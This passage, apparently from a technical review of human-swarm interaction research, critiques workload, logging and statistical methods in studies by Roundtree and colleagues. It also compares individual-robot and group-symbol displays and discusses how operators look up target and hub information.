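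The performance subscale causes the most confusion because it runs from success to failure, so a high score means operators thought they had done badly. In the display comparison, the score averaged 10.7 on the individual-robot display and 5.1 on the group-symbol display. Roundtree and colleagues interpret the lower score as lower perceived performance. But on each display the six subscale averages add up to the overall workload score, so a higher performance score means more workload. Operators using the group-symbol display therefore either felt more successful or gave performance less weight.

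Operators fill in the questionnaire after a whole trial, so these experiments could not separate the workload of easy decisions from that of hard ones. Giving the questionnaire after each part of the trial would solve this but take a few more minutes.

### What the interface can log

Software can record every click without disturbing the operator. The main measures are these:

| Measure | Definition | Main weakness |
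|---|---|---|
| Observation clicks | Clicks on a collective or target that don't lead to a command | Some are slips or unfinished commands |
| Commands per decision | Investigate, abandon and decide commands sent during one decision | Longer decisions leave time for more commands |
| Interventions | Abandon commands against a target with at least 10% support | Includes harmful interventions |
| Window time | Share of the decision time for which an information window is open | The operator may not be reading it |
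| Screen clutter | Share of the screen's pixels that objects cover | Ignores movement |
| Click distance | Pixels between a click and the object that a probe asks about | Clicks on command buttons distort it |

These measures describe an operator's activity, which can be good or bad. An operator may abandon a valuable target by mistake or to keep two collectives from choosing it. Interventions therefore help in judging supervision only if the log also shows which other options were available and what the collective chose afterwards. Roundtree and colleagues could not link interventions to particular decisions, which may explain the inconsistent counts mentioned earlier.

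The published percentages for observation clicks may not match their stated definition. Cody and colleagues define them as observations divided by all the operator's actions in a decision, and report an average of 22.6% for targets with the bias-reducing model. But the median is 0 and the standard deviation is 41.9 points. A yes-or-no measure with an average of 0.226 has a standard deviation of √(0.226 × 0.774), or about 0.42, almost exactly the reported figure. The 22.6% is therefore probably the share of decisions in which operators made an observation click, not a measure of how many clicks they made.

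Roundtree and colleagues calculate clutter across the whole screen as

clutter (%) = 100 × (fixed panels + hubs + targets + robots + information windows) / total pixels

where each item is an area in pixels. Their screen had 2,073,600 pixels. The fixed panels took up 493,414 of them, or 24%. All 800 robots together covered 51,200 pixels (2.5%), and one target's information window covered 32,922 (1.6%). By this measure, 800 moving robots add about as much clutter as one and a half stationary windows, although they may be far more distracting.

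The average clutter on the two displays differed by about one percentage point. The researchers did not know the screen size for the group-symbol display and used the other display's dimensions, so such a small gap means little. They also calculated local clutter within 500 m of the object in a probe, and some values reached 177%. The software had not recorded where the windows were, so the calculation assumed that none overlapped, and it added the areas together when a probe concerned several objects.

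Click distance, measured from the operator's last click to the target a probe concerns, was meant to show where operators were paying attention. If a probe concerns Target 3 and the operator last clicked on Target 4 beside it, the distance is short. But sending a command takes several clicks in a panel at the lower left of the screen, far from most targets, so an operator who is busy commanding Target 3 may seem to be attending to something else. Operators who only watch don't click. For the period when operators were being asked the question, Roundtree and colleagues could calculate a distance for only 464 of 670 probes with the bias-reducing model.

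### Eye tracking and physiological measures

An eye tracker would replace much of this guesswork by showing whether an operator read an open window, which targets they compared before sending a command, and how long each collective went unwatched. Roundtree and colleagues had no eye tracker and recommend one for future work. An evaluator would still need probes to check whether the operator understood what they looked at.

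Heart rate, skin conductance and pupil size can track workload from moment to moment, while a questionnaire gives one figure per trial. These physiological measures could show whether strain rises when two collectives approach commitment at the same time. But each also responds to things other than workload. Pupils react to light, for example, so two displays of different brightness could produce different pupil sizes even if mental effort were the same.

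Researchers still depend heavily on self-ratings, as a recent study of swarm operators shows. In *From One to Many*, Kaduk, Cavdan and colleagues (2024) asked 18 people to keep small wheeled robots inside an arena by pressing a single button that made the robots turn. Between 1 and 15 robots moved at a time, for one, three or five minutes, and everyone completed all 24 combinations. Participants generally rated the task as more difficult and more arousing when more robots were moving, even though they always used the same button. The ratings can't show when in a trial the strain rose, or whether it affected performance. Participants watched a relaxing video before every trial to return them to a similar state, and physiological studies would need the same precaution.

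### Statistical traps

The 56 operators in the display experiments made 12 decisions each with a given decision procedure, 672 in total. Many of Roundtree and colleagues' tests treat these as 672 independent results, although decisions by the same person tend to be alike. A standard approximation for the equivalent number of independent decisions is

effective number = 672 / (1 + 11*ρ*)

where *ρ* is the correlation between decisions by the same operator. If *ρ* is 0.1, the 672 decisions are worth about 320 independent ones, and if it is 0.3, about 156. The published *p*-values for success rate and decision time are therefore probably too small when they compare displays. The comparison of probe accuracy between displays avoids this problem because it uses one score for each of the 56 operators.

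Comparisons between decision procedures are also flawed. The same people used both procedures, but the researchers analyzed the results with a Mann-Whitney-Wilcoxon test, which is designed for two separate groups. The test doesn't compare each operator's results under one procedure with their results under the other, so it can miss real differences.

The number of tests also matters. For screen clutter alone, Roundtree and colleagues compared two displays and two decision procedures at three moments and for four groupings of the probes, which makes 48 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 48 tests would produce 2.4 false positives on average if nothing had any effect. They report no correction for this. The Bonferroni method, a strict correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests and would require *p* below about 0.001. Isolated results with *p* between 0.01 and 0.05 deserve little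 confidence, especially the many weak correlations.

The participants' rankings of the decision models in *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* should be disregarded, because the text and the table contradict each other. At the end of the experiment, participants ranked the models for responsiveness, for their own ability to choose the best target and for how well they understood the collectives. The text says that users of the individual-robot display ranked the bias-reducing model best on all three, but the table, where 1 is the best rank, shows the operator-dependent model ahead on all three. For the group-symbol display, the text and the table also disagree about responsiveness and understanding. That table would also mean that all 28 participants ranked the operator-dependent model last for responsiveness and first for understanding, which looks more like a coding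 error than real agreement.

### A plan for a new study

A new comparison of displays could avoid most of these problems without much extra equipment.

1. Randomly assign operators to displays within each site, and give everyone the same training, screen and background tests. In the earlier comparison, only users of the individual-robot display took a test of working memory, so the results can't show whether memory matters less with the other display.
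2. Vary the order of decision procedures and of easy and hard parts evenly across operators. Use the same target layouts for both displays, and run the collectives on those layouts without an operator as a baseline.
3. Return the hubs to fixed positions after each decision. Otherwise an operator's first choice affects how difficult the second one is.
4. Choose one main outcome in advance, such as success on hard decisions. Report value lost and decision time as secondary outcomes, and correct for the number of tests.
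5. Use live probes in some trials, frozen probes in others and none in the rest. The trials without probes show how much the questions themselves change behaviour. Balance the three levels of awareness and record the time to answer.
6. Collect SART and NASA Task Load Index ratings after each easy or hard part, and publish the separate ratings along with the totals.
7. Log every click, command and window position with a timestamp, together with the support for each target at that moment. Add eye tracking if the budget allows.
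8. Analyse the decisions with a mixed model, which gives each operator a baseline of their own. Kaduk and colleagues did this for their ratings. For a correct or incorrect choice, the model would be logistic, with display, decision procedure, difficulty and trial order as predictors and a random intercept for each operator.
9. Set the sample size by the number of operators. Asking 28 people for more decisions each gives a better estimate of how those 28 perform, but does much less to show how the next operator will.

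## Choosing a display: every robot or one symbol per group

Roundtree and colleagues used most of these measures to compare a display that shows all 800 drones individually with one that shows only a symbol for each group. Operators chose better targets with the group symbols, though differences between the two groups of participants may explain part of the gap.

### What the operator sees

Both displays have a map of the city in the centre of the screen and a command panel at the lower left. A log at the upper right lists each collective's commands, with a green dot beside those still running and a red dot beside finished ones.

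On the individual-robot display, each hub is a rectangle with a Roman numeral from I to IV, and each target is a rectangle with a number from 0 to 15. Higher-value targets are a brighter, more opaque green. Two hundred small marks, one per drone, surround each hub. Uncommitted drones are yellow, favouring drones are green, and committed and executing drones are both blue. Favouring drones form streams between the hub and their target as they fly back and forth to reassess it. The target's symbol does not show how many supporters it has.

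On the group-symbol display, each hub is a grey and white rectangle with four quadrants, labelled U, F, C and X for uncommitted, favouring, committed and executing. The white of a quadrant gets brighter as more members enter that state. Each target is a square. Its top half is green and shows value, as on the other display. Its bottom half is blue, and a brighter, more opaque blue means more support from whichever collective favours the target most. The symbol doesn't show which collective that is. A blue outline appears around the target when support passes 30%. When the collective starts to move, the outlines of the hub and the target turn green, and the hub's outline travels across the map to the target.

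Suppose a collective is leaning towards Target 4, which is close but mediocre, while the better Target 9 has few supporters. On the group-symbol display, Target 4 has a dull green top and a bright blue bottom, while Target 9 has a bright green top and a dull blue bottom. On the individual-robot display, the operator has to notice that a thick stream of green drones leads to the duller of two green rectangles.

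Both displays show some information only when the operator clicks. Left-clicking a hub outlines the targets within its range, in white if the collective supports them, yellow if it has explored them but doesn't support them, and red if the operator has abandoned them. Right-clicking a hub opens a window with the number of members in each state, and right-clicking a target opens one with each collective's support as a percentage.

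### Success and awareness

The table compares 28 operators on each display, all using the bias-reducing model. It also includes results from simulations that Roundtree and colleagues ran without an operator for each experiment.

| | Individual-robot display | Group-symbol display |
|---|---|---|
| Success, all decisions | 75.0% | 88.4% |
| Success, easy | 81.4% | 94.4% |
| Success, hard | 66.2% | 81.4% |
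| Success without an operator, all | 73.7% | 74.6% |
| Success without an operator, easy | 77.2% | 76.7% |
| Success without an operator, hard | 62.1% | 64.0% |
| Probe accuracy, all questions | 65.3% | 89.9% |
| Probe accuracy, perception | 58.6% | 91.7% |
| Probe accuracy, comprehension | 72.3% | 88.4% |
| Probe accuracy, projection | 65.5% | 89.9% |

Without an operator, the collectives did about equally well in both experiments. Operators with group symbols raised the overall success rate by 14 percentage points, while operators who could see every drone raised it by one. At each level of difficulty, the gains were about 17 points with group symbols and 4 points with individual drones. The overall gains are smaller, probably because the simulations had a different mix of easy and hard decisions.

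Operators using the individual-robot display cut about 30 seconds from the average decision, while those using the group-symbol display cut about 50 seconds.

Roundtree and colleagues report that operators on both displays succeeded significantly more often than the simulations. For the individual-robot display, this result is probably an artefact of the statistical test. Each operator's decision scored either 0 or 100%, while each simulated score was an average over repeated runs, with a median of 70%. The test ranks all the scores, so it can give a significant result for two such sets even when their averages are almost equal.

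Operators using the group-symbol display did better on the probes at all three levels of awareness, most of all for perception. They also rated their understanding higher, at 6.1 out of 7 compared with 5.0. However, 16 of the 24 probe questions relied on numbers in the information windows, so part of the advantage may come from the windows rather than the symbols.

The group-symbol display did worse on one measure. Operators using it abandoned the best target 44% of the time on average, compared with 32% for operators who saw every robot. The difference was not statistically significant, and abandoning the best target makes sense if another collective is already heading there. But Roundtree and colleagues suspect that a target's value is harder to see when it fills only half the symbol.

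### Workload

Roundtree and colleagues report workload scores for both displays with two decision procedures. Each subscale again has a maximum of 33.3, and a higher performance score means more workload.

| | Individual robots, bias-reducing | Group symbols, bias-reducing | Individual robots, operator-dependent | Group symbols, operator-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 19.3 | 23.6 | 18.3 | 16.5 |
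| Physical demand | 1.7 | 0.5 | 6.1 | 1.8 |
| Time pressure | 11.8 | 10.9 | 8.9 | 7.5 |
| Performance | 10.7 | 5.1 | 9.1 | 5.2 |
| Effort | 11.4 | 12.3 | 14.3 | 12.5 |
| Frustration | 7.4 | 4.7 | 3.8 | 7.1 |
| Overall | 62.1 | 57.1 | 60.4 | 50.6 |

With the bias-reducing model, the overall score was 5 points lower on the group-symbol display, but this difference was not statistically significant. The difference comes entirely from the performance subscale, since the other five subscales add up to 51.5 on the individual-robot display and 52.0 on the group-symbol display. The symbols therefore didn't make the work noticeably lighter, although operators were more successful with them and probably felt more successful too.

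Mental demand was significantly higher with group symbols. Roundtree and colleagues suggest that operators had to infer from the symbols what they could have seen directly by watching individual drones move. But with the operator-dependent model, mental demand was slightly lower with group symbols, even though the symbols were the same. Perhaps the symbols are demanding mainly when an operator has to anticipate what a collective will do by itself, though practice may also have helped.

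### Spatial ability and memory

On the individual-robot display, operators with better spatial reasoning answered somewhat more questions correctly (a correlation of 0.17 across all questions and 0.27 for comprehension questions). Roundtree and colleagues found no such correlation on the group-symbol display and concluded that group symbols reduce the need for particular abilities.

The evidence for this is weak. A correlation of 0.17 accounts for about 3% of the variation in accuracy. With 28 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.37 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the published *p*-values make sense only if the analysis treated each answer as coming from a different person. Scores on the group-symbol display were also close to 90%, so ability could make little difference to them.

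Spatial ability can also matter with group symbols, as it did for hard decisions with the original model. How much it matters may therefore depend on the decision procedure as well as the display.

Working memory, which was tested only in users of the individual-robot display, correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.45 for projection questions). This is plausible because an operator has to remember how a stream of drones looked earlier to tell whether it is growing.

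### More clutter, better results

The group-symbol display was slightly more cluttered, even though it doesn't show individual drones. While operators were being asked a question, objects covered 31.4% of the screen on average, compared with 30.3% on the individual-robot display. The difference came from information windows that operators left open.

The published areas allow a rough estimate of how many windows this involved. The drones account for about 2.5 percentage points of clutter on the individual-robot display. Without them, the displays differ by about 3.6 points, or 75,000 pixels, which is slightly more than the area of two target windows. This again assumes that both groups had the same screen size.

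Greater clutter also went with slightly better answers on the group-symbol display. The correlation between clutter and accuracy was 0.16 for perception questions with the bias-reducing model and 0.45 for projection questions with the operator-dependent model. These correlations don't show that clutter helps, because the windows contained answers to many of the questions and more careful operators may have opened more of them.

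Reducing the total covered area is therefore a poor goal for a designer, because it could lead to smaller or fewer windows and take away numbers that operators use. It would be more useful to measure how long operators take to find the information they need and how often one object hides another that matters. Putting the most useful numbers on the symbols could reduce both. For example, Roundtree and colleagues suggest that a hub favouring Target 8 could display "F8".

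### Did the display cause the difference?

The 13.4-point gap in success is unlikely to be due to chance. It would be about 2.2 standard errors even if decisions by the same operator had a correlation of 0.3. The group-symbol display did better on easy and hard decisions, and with both decision procedures. Easier layouts can't explain the result either, because the collectives did about equally well without operators.

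Differences between the two groups of operators are harder to rule out. The operators attended different universities, took part in separate experiments and used different screens. A distance of 500 m took up 254 pixels on the individual-robot display and 218 on the group-symbol display. Half of the operators on the group-symbol display also had extra practice with the original model. Comparing only the other half with the operators at Oregon State would remove the difference in practice.

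Random assignment would solve these problems, but it wouldn't show whether hiding the drones helps, because the group-symbol display also adds information, most importantly the blue half that shows support for each target. An experiment could separate these effects by testing four versions of the display, with drones visible or hidden and support shown on the targets or not. If showing support on the targets accounts for most of the benefit, designers could add it to the individual-robot display and keep the drones visible.

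The results show that operators can supervise this task well without seeing individual drones. They probably also benefit from seeing a target's value and support side by side, because they need to compare the two.

### Summarising a swarm that moves

In the target-selection task, the hub stays still during deliberation, and any one drone's position hardly matters. Other swarms move as a group, and their operators need to know where the group is and how far it has spread.

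Walker, Lewis and Sycara (2016), in *The Effect of Display Type on Operator Prediction of Future Swarm States*, asked people to predict how a swarm would move. They compared four displays:

- the position and heading of every robot
- the swarm's average position with an ellipse around it
- a few "leader" robots at the edge of the swarm
- a few leaders spread throughout the swarm

People predicted the swarm's future state as accurately from the centre and ellipse as from the full display. They did worse with either set of leaders, perhaps because a few robots don't reliably show where the whole group is centred or how far it spreads.

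Drawing the centre may also correct a common error. According to *Human perception and prediction of robot swarm motion*, people who judge the centre of a stationary group of triangles place it too far in the direction the group seems to be heading.

A summary can also help with steering. *Steering a Particle Swarm Using Global Inputs and Swarm Statistics* (Shahrokhi, Lin and colleagues, 2017) describes an online game in which players steered 100 simulated particles to push an object to a goal. All the particles received the same command, and the software randomly chose one of four displays for each trial. Players were fastest when they saw only the average position, although the researchers had expected them to do worse as they saw less. They were slower with the average and an ellipse, slower still when they saw every particle, and slowest with the convex hull, an outline stretched around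 the outermost particles.

Early testers found 100 separate particles overwhelming. They also disliked the convex hull, because one particle stuck behind an obstacle could stretch the outline across empty space. The results may make some displays look better than they were, since the researchers recorded times only for successful trials and removed any longer than 300 seconds. The average times would not show whether one display made more people give up.

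In an earlier experiment that Roundtree and colleagues describe, operators guiding a swarm to a destination while avoiding certain areas performed worse with abstract displays that summarized the swarm than with displays of individual robots. This happened both with and without obstacles, so obstacles alone can't explain the difference.

The difference may lie in what counts as success. A player pushing an object needs most of the particles behind it and can ignore a few stragglers. An operator keeping a swarm out of a forbidden area needs to know where the swarm's edge is. An average position doesn't show the edge, and an ellipse or convex hull can include areas with no robots. A summary therefore helps if the details it removes don't affect the operator's decision, and it can cause mistakes if they do.

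### When individual robots matter

*Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025) describes a tablet display that draws every robot in a simulated swarm of 20. The researchers based the display on ten design principles they derived from earlier research, such as reducing what operators have to remember and directing their attention to important changes.

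The robots search for a target in an area 120 m across, while messages warn the operator of hazards. Active robots are dark blue, trapped ones yellow and deactivated ones light blue. The operator can tap squares on the map to make the robots avoid them, or swipe near a trapped robot to free it. These actions require the operator to know where particular robots are.

Thirty-one people each completed six five-minute tasks, making 186 in total. At least one active robot was within 12 m of the target at the end of 98% of tasks. Half of the active robots were that close in 85% of tasks, and all of them were in only 19%. The paper's abstract says that more than half of the robots reached the target in 67% of tasks, but 67% is the share of tasks in which the average position of the active robots was within 12 m of the target.

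Results also depended on the type of hazard:

| Median per participant | Scattered hazards | Moving hazards | Spreading hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from target to average position | 5.8 m | 6.0 m | 16.7 m |
| Distance from target to farthest active robot | 46.1 m | 42.1 m | 74.3 m |
| Robots lost, out of 20 | 3.5 | 7.0 | 4.5 |

With scattered hazards, a symbol at the average position would have appeared almost on top of the target while one robot was 46 m away. With moving hazards, the surviving robots finished just as close to the target, but twice as many robots were lost. An operator who saw only the average position would miss both the distant robot and the additional losses.

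The study tested only one display, so it can't show that this design was better than another. The robots also search by themselves, and some would probably have reached the target without help. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025), a companion paper by the same team, found that people with better perception and projection tended to perform better. This supports measuring awareness in such tasks but doesn't show which display produces it.

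### How to choose a display

1. **Write down the decision the operator has to make.** List the facts that could change it, and choose a display that shows those facts directly.

| The operator's question | Suitable display | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which target should this collective choose? | Group symbols with value and support | High success in the target-selection task |
| Where is the swarm heading? | Average position and ellipse | Predictions as accurate as with every robot |
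| Is a robot trapped or close to a hazard? | Individual robots | An average hides exceptions |
| In which direction is support growing? | Radial display around the hub | Its shape extends towards the favoured direction |
| Which areas need attention? | Heat map | It shows differences between places |

There is less evidence for radial displays and heat maps. Roundtree and colleagues describe radial displays that helped operators anticipate where a collective would go. Kaduk and colleagues cite earlier work in which a heat map of the whole swarm was more useful than data from each robot. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a military interface with a similar grid, which changes as the swarm gathers information about opposing forces. A similar overlay could show where robots have a network connection.

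2. **Look for cases that a summary would hide.** A swarm that splits in two has an average position between the halves, where there may be no robots at all. If such cases matter, the display can combine a group symbol with markers for stragglers, trapped robots or separate subgroups. The operator then sees the exceptions without having to watch every robot.

3. **Check whether the robots fit on the screen.** On the individual-robot display, each drone covers 64 pixels, and a collective's search area covers about 203,000. Two hundred drones fill 6% of that area. About 3,200 would fill it completely if none overlapped, and patterns would be hard to see long before then. Smaller marks or a zoom function would raise the limit. Small groups can also be demanding, as Kaduk's participants found when the number of moving robots rose from 1 to 15.

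4. **Calculate how much data the display needs.** Drawing 800 drones requires two coordinates and a state for each, or 2,400 numbers per update. The group symbols need far fewer. Four collectives with four state counts each make 16 numbers, and 16 targets with one value and four levels of support each make 80, for a total of 96. If each number takes four bytes and the screen updates ten times a second, the individual-robot display needs about 770 kilobits per second and the group-symbol display about 31.

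The choice of display also depends on what data the robots can send. Walker (2017) points out in *Improving Operator Recognition and Prediction of Emergent Swarm Behaviors* that limited bandwidth, delays and simple hardware often make it impossible to track every robot in real time. If drones can report only when they return to the hub, the operator has no live positions for those still away. A group symbol can still show the latest reports if it also shows how old they are.

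5. **Allow for delays.** Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency*, found that delays made it harder to guide a swarm to targets. A display that predicted the robots' positions 20 seconds ahead helped remove this effect. Predictions are only as good as the model behind them, so the display should make clear which positions are predicted and which are measured.

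6. **Test the display on the decisions that matter most.** Compare it with at least one alternative and with the swarm running alone. The individual-robot display looked reasonably good with a 75% success rate, until the simulations showed that the collectives could reach almost 74% without anyone watching.

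## How operators look up supporting information

Any display leaves out some facts that the operator must click to see. An operator with four collectives has to decide which facts are worth looking up, because each lookup takes attention away from the collectives, which keep moving.

### What needs a click

| What the operator wants to know | Individual-robot display | Group-symbol display |
|---|---|---|
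| How valuable a target is | Glance (green) | Glance (green) |
| Roughly how much support it has | Glance (stream of drones) | Glance (blue half) |
| Whether support has passed 30% | Right-click the target | Glance (blue outline) |
| Which collective supports it | Glance (the hub the stream leads to) | Right-click the target |
| Exact support from each collective | Right-click the target | Right-click the target |
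| Exact number of members in each state | Right-click the hub | Right-click the hub |
| Which targets are in range or abandoned | Left-click the hub | Left-click the hub |

By glancing at the symbols, an operator can estimate that Target 9 has a fair amount of support, but can't tell that it has 50 supporters and needs one more investigate command before the operator can commit the collective.

With group symbols, the operator sometimes has to click to open a window showing which collective's support the blue half represents. Roundtree and colleagues give the example of a target in range of both Collective I and Collective III. If only Collective I were in range, the support would have to come from it, and the operator wouldn't need the window.

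Left-clicking a hub takes little extra effort because operators already do it when issuing a command. However, the click selects that hub for the next command, so an operator who checks another collective's range halfway through a command has to select the first hub again. A right-click opens a window that covers part of the map until the operator drags it aside or closes it.

The larger problem with lookups is the time they take. If a lookup takes five seconds, checking all 16 targets would take 80 seconds. Four collectives together make about one decision a minute, so one of them would probably have moved before the operator finished, and the first numbers would be out of date.

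The numbers can also mislead operators. Roundtree and colleagues report that a few drones sometimes got lost when their hub moved. Because drones receive commands only in the hub, the lost ones could keep exploring a target that the operator had abandoned, and the target's window would still show some support. Operators may have repeated the abandon command to bring that figure to zero, although one command was enough.

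### A theory of searching under a time cost

Pirolli and Card (1999), in *Information Foraging*, compare a person looking for information to an animal looking for food. An animal feeds in patches, such as berry bushes, and has to decide when to leave one for the next. Information also comes in patches, such as piles of documents or pages of search results. The searcher's rate of gain is

*R* = *G* / (*T*<sub>B</sub> + *T*<sub>W</sub>)

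where *G* is the value of the information gained, *T*<sub>B</sub> is the time spent moving between patches and *T*<sub>W</sub> is the time spent within them. To get the highest rate, the searcher should leave a patch when its rate of return falls to the average for the whole environment. The richer the other patches are, or the quicker they are to reach, the sooner it pays to leave.

For an operator, each information window is a small patch. *T*<sub>B</sub> is the time spent finding and right-clicking the target, and *T*<sub>W</sub> is the time spent reading. The theory favours short visits because the operator can read a support figure in a second or two, and the figure then changes only as members change their opinions.

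Pirolli and Card also describe enrichment, in which people rearrange their surroundings to make information easier to reach. Leaving a window open is an example, because the next check takes a glance instead of a click, but it also makes the map more crowded.

The theory fits this task imperfectly because *G* is hard to measure. The difference between 58 and 61 supporters determines whether a decide command will work, but the difference between 20 and 23 rarely matters. A practical measure of a lookup's value is the chance that it will change the operator's next command. Roundtree and colleagues did not test the theory, but their data show when operators used the windows more.

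### More lookups on hard decisions

The table gives averages for the bias-reducing model. The rates per minute and the minutes open are calculated from the other rows.

| | Individual robots, easy | Individual robots, hard | Group symbols, easy | Group symbols, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-clicks on targets per decision | 2.64 | 4.77 | 2.61 | 3.64 |
| Frequency of access per target | 1.70 | 2.23 | 1.57 | 1.79 |
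| Decision time (minutes) | 3.77 | 5.09 | 3.37 | 4.67 |
| Right-clicks per minute | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Share of decision an average window was open | 27.5% | 19.9% | 30.5% | 26.1% |
| Minutes an average window was open | 1.04 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.22 |

The right-click count includes closing a window as well as opening it, so 4.77 clicks may mean only two or three lookups. Roundtree and colleagues did not report a test comparing easy and hard decisions. If every decision is treated as independent, the increase is about 4.5 standard errors with the individual-robot display and 2.6 with group symbols, so chance is unlikely to explain either increase.

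Operators returned to the same targets more often on hard decisions and seem to have consulted more targets. Dividing clicks per decision by the frequency per target gives about 1.6 targets per easy decision and 2.1 per hard decision with the individual-robot display, and about 1.7 and 2.0 with group symbols. These estimates would be lower if the frequency counts only openings, but they would still rise with difficulty.

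With group symbols, operators clicked at almost the same rate on easy and hard decisions, so the extra lookups on hard decisions can be explained by those decisions taking longer. With the individual-robot display, their click rate was about a third higher on hard decisions than on easy ones. This is probably because hard decisions require comparing support for two targets, and operators have to check more windows when the targets' symbols don't show that support.

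Operators also clicked on hubs to check which targets were in range, and did so more often when decisions were hard. With the bias-reducing model, the figure Cody and colleagues report rose from 80% for easy decisions to 93% for hard ones. With the original model, which usually fails on hard decisions if left alone, it rose from 66% to 94%. Like the figures for targets, these are probably percentages of decisions.

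### Frequency is different from duration

The last two rows of the table show why an evaluator should measure frequency and duration separately. With the individual-robot display, an average target window was open for 27.5% of an easy decision and 19.9% of a hard one, which looks like less checking. But hard decisions took longer:

- Easy: 27.5% of 3.77 minutes ≈ 1.04 minutes
- Hard: 19.9% of 5.09 minutes ≈ 1.01 minutes

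Windows were therefore open for about a minute on average in both cases, while the number of clicks rose by 80%. Operators seem to have visited the windows more often, but for less time. Foraging theory would predict this if a hard decision offers more windows worth reading, although operators may not be reading every window they have open.

Multiplying the average share of decision time that a window is open by the average decision length only approximates how long the window is open on average. Suppose a window is open for half of a two-minute decision and a tenth of an eight-minute one. The true average is 0.9 minutes, but the average share (30%) times the average length (five minutes) gives 1.5. The calculation can show that the large drop in percentage is misleading, but it is too imprecise to interpret differences of a few seconds. A log of opening and closing times would give the exact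 durations.

### Why responsibility may drive checking

The operator-dependent model changed the duration of lookups more than their number.

| | Individual robots, bias-reducing | Individual robots, operator-dependent | Group symbols, bias-reducing | Group symbols, operator-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of decision the chosen target's window was open | 21.6% | 50.6% | 30.6% | 43.9% |
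| Approximate minutes | 0.9 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Right-clicks on targets per decision | 3.54 | 3.75 | 3.09 | 3.04 |

Operators clicked on targets about as often with both models, but they left the chosen target's window open much longer when the collective could not decide by itself. They were probably checking how much more support the target needed, since they had to build support to 30% themselves, whereas the bias-reducing model let them look elsewhere.

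The difference between the displays supports this explanation. The window's share of decision time rose by 29 percentage points with the individual-robot display and by 13 with group symbols. Only the group symbols have a blue outline that marks 30% support, so users of the other display needed the number more.

With the individual-robot display, operators right-clicked on hubs less often when they were responsible for decisions. Clicks fell from 1.55 per decision with the bias-reducing model to 0.88 with the operator-dependent one. The counts in a hub's window matter most when the collective might commit by itself. The experiment with group symbols did not record which hub an operator clicked. When operators were in charge, the difficulty of a decision made little difference to how often they clicked on targets. They averaged 3.80 clicks per easy decision and 3.67 per hard one with the individual-robot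 display, and 2.95 and 3.15 with group symbols. A hard decision may need no closer watching than an easy one when no collective is rushing towards a nearby target.

Practice could also explain this, since operators may have learned by their last trial to keep useful windows open. The measure also depends on hindsight. Operators naturally watch the target they are promoting, and it often becomes the chosen target because they promoted it.

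### Whether lookups improve decisions

The evidence that lookups help is weak. Roundtree and colleagues found four correlations between right-clicks on targets and success with *p*-values of 0.05 or less:

| Display and decision procedure | Decisions | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Individual robots, bias-reducing | All | −0.13 |
| Individual robots, operator-dependent | All | 0.10 |
| Individual robots, operator-dependent | Hard | 0.18 |
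| Group symbols, bias-reducing | Hard | 0.17 |

Even the largest correlation accounts for only about 3% of the variation in success. Two displays, two models and three groupings of decisions gave 12 possible correlations, and chance alone would produce an average of 0.6 significant ones at this threshold. Four were significant, but none had a *p*-value below 0.02, and the tests treated decisions by the same operator as independent.

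Operators can produce the same record of clicks whether they are checking usefully or are confused. One operator might open three windows, find that the best target has too little support, and correct the collective. Another might open the same three windows because they can't make sense of the map. Useful checking raises the correlation between opening windows and performance, while confusion lowers it.

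Operators also look up more information and succeed less often on hard decisions, which would produce a negative correlation across all decisions even if lookups had no effect. By a rough calculation from the published averages, difficulty accounts for about −0.04 of the −0.13 correlation.

Roundtree and colleagues found that how long the chosen target's window stayed open correlated with success only for group symbols with the bias-reducing model (0.11 for all decisions and 0.16 for hard ones). They found no correlation for hub windows.

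Lookups also can't prevent every mistake, because a target's window shows its support but not its value. An operator who misjudges the best target's value from its shade of green could still abandon it. Operators usually abandoned targets without the window open. With the bias-reducing model, the window was open for 24% of abandoned targets with the individual-robot display and 34% with group symbols.

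### The effect of the probe questions

Operators looked up some of the information to answer the probe questions rather than to make decisions. Of the 16 questions that relied on the windows, 13 required a target window.

This also weakens the evidence that lookups improve understanding. With the individual-robot display and the bias-reducing model, operators who right-clicked more targets in the 15 seconds before a comprehension question were more likely to answer it correctly (a correlation of 0.37). Roundtree and colleagues write in *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* that fewer clicks went with better answers, but the correlation they report is positive. They suggest that operators learned when to expect a question and prepared their windows. Having the answer already open would help them answer the question even if it didn't help with the task.

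Operators may have opened windows more often in the 15 seconds before each question, but the reported figures are ambiguous. In that time, they right-clicked targets about 1.7 times with the individual-robot display and 1.5 times with group symbols. The averages per decision imply a usual rate of about 0.8 clicks per 15 seconds across the four collectives, which suggests an increase before questions. However, the paper also reports totals of 97 and 82 right-clicks on targets per operator, more than twice what those averages imply for one trial. If the totals cover both models, they roughly agree with the averages, and operators did click more often before questions. If they cover only the bias-reducing model, the usual rate was about 1.8 clicks per 15 seconds, so there was no increase, and the averages per decision omit more than half of the clicks.

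### What to move onto the map

A fact belongs on the main display if operators often look it up and it could change their next command. By that test, four changes are worth trying:

- **Show the leading collective and its support on each target.** A label such as "III 25%" would save the operator from opening a window to see who supports it and how close it is to 30%. Roundtree and colleagues suggest both the number and the name.
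- **Show the leading target on each hub.** The "F8" label described earlier would save the operator from searching the map for blue symbols.
- **Show how many investigate commands a target still needs.** With the operator-dependent model, a target with 38 supporters needs three more commands of ten members each to reach 60, unless members find it themselves. This would replace the gauge that operators seem to have made from open windows.
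- **Show zero support for abandoned targets.** The display could count lost drones separately, so that a leftover figure wouldn't look like a failed command.

The full breakdown of members by state and the support from minor backers can stay in the windows. New labels should not shrink the green area, which may already be too small. Such changes may reduce lookups, since lookups fell with the redesigned displays that Bhagat Smith and colleagues tested.

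### Finding over-checking and under-checking in logs

Total right-clicks on targets ranged from 4 to 352 with the individual-robot display and from 23 to 278 with group symbols. The correlations were too weak to identify an ideal number, so a simple limit on clicks would not show which operators check too much or too little. An evaluator should consider what the operator could have learned from each lookup and what was happening elsewhere.

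| Pattern in the log | Possible problem | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Reopening a window several times while support barely changes, without sending a command | Over-checking | A probe question about that target |
| Opening windows for one collective while another commits to a poor target | Over-checking | No member had found a better target |
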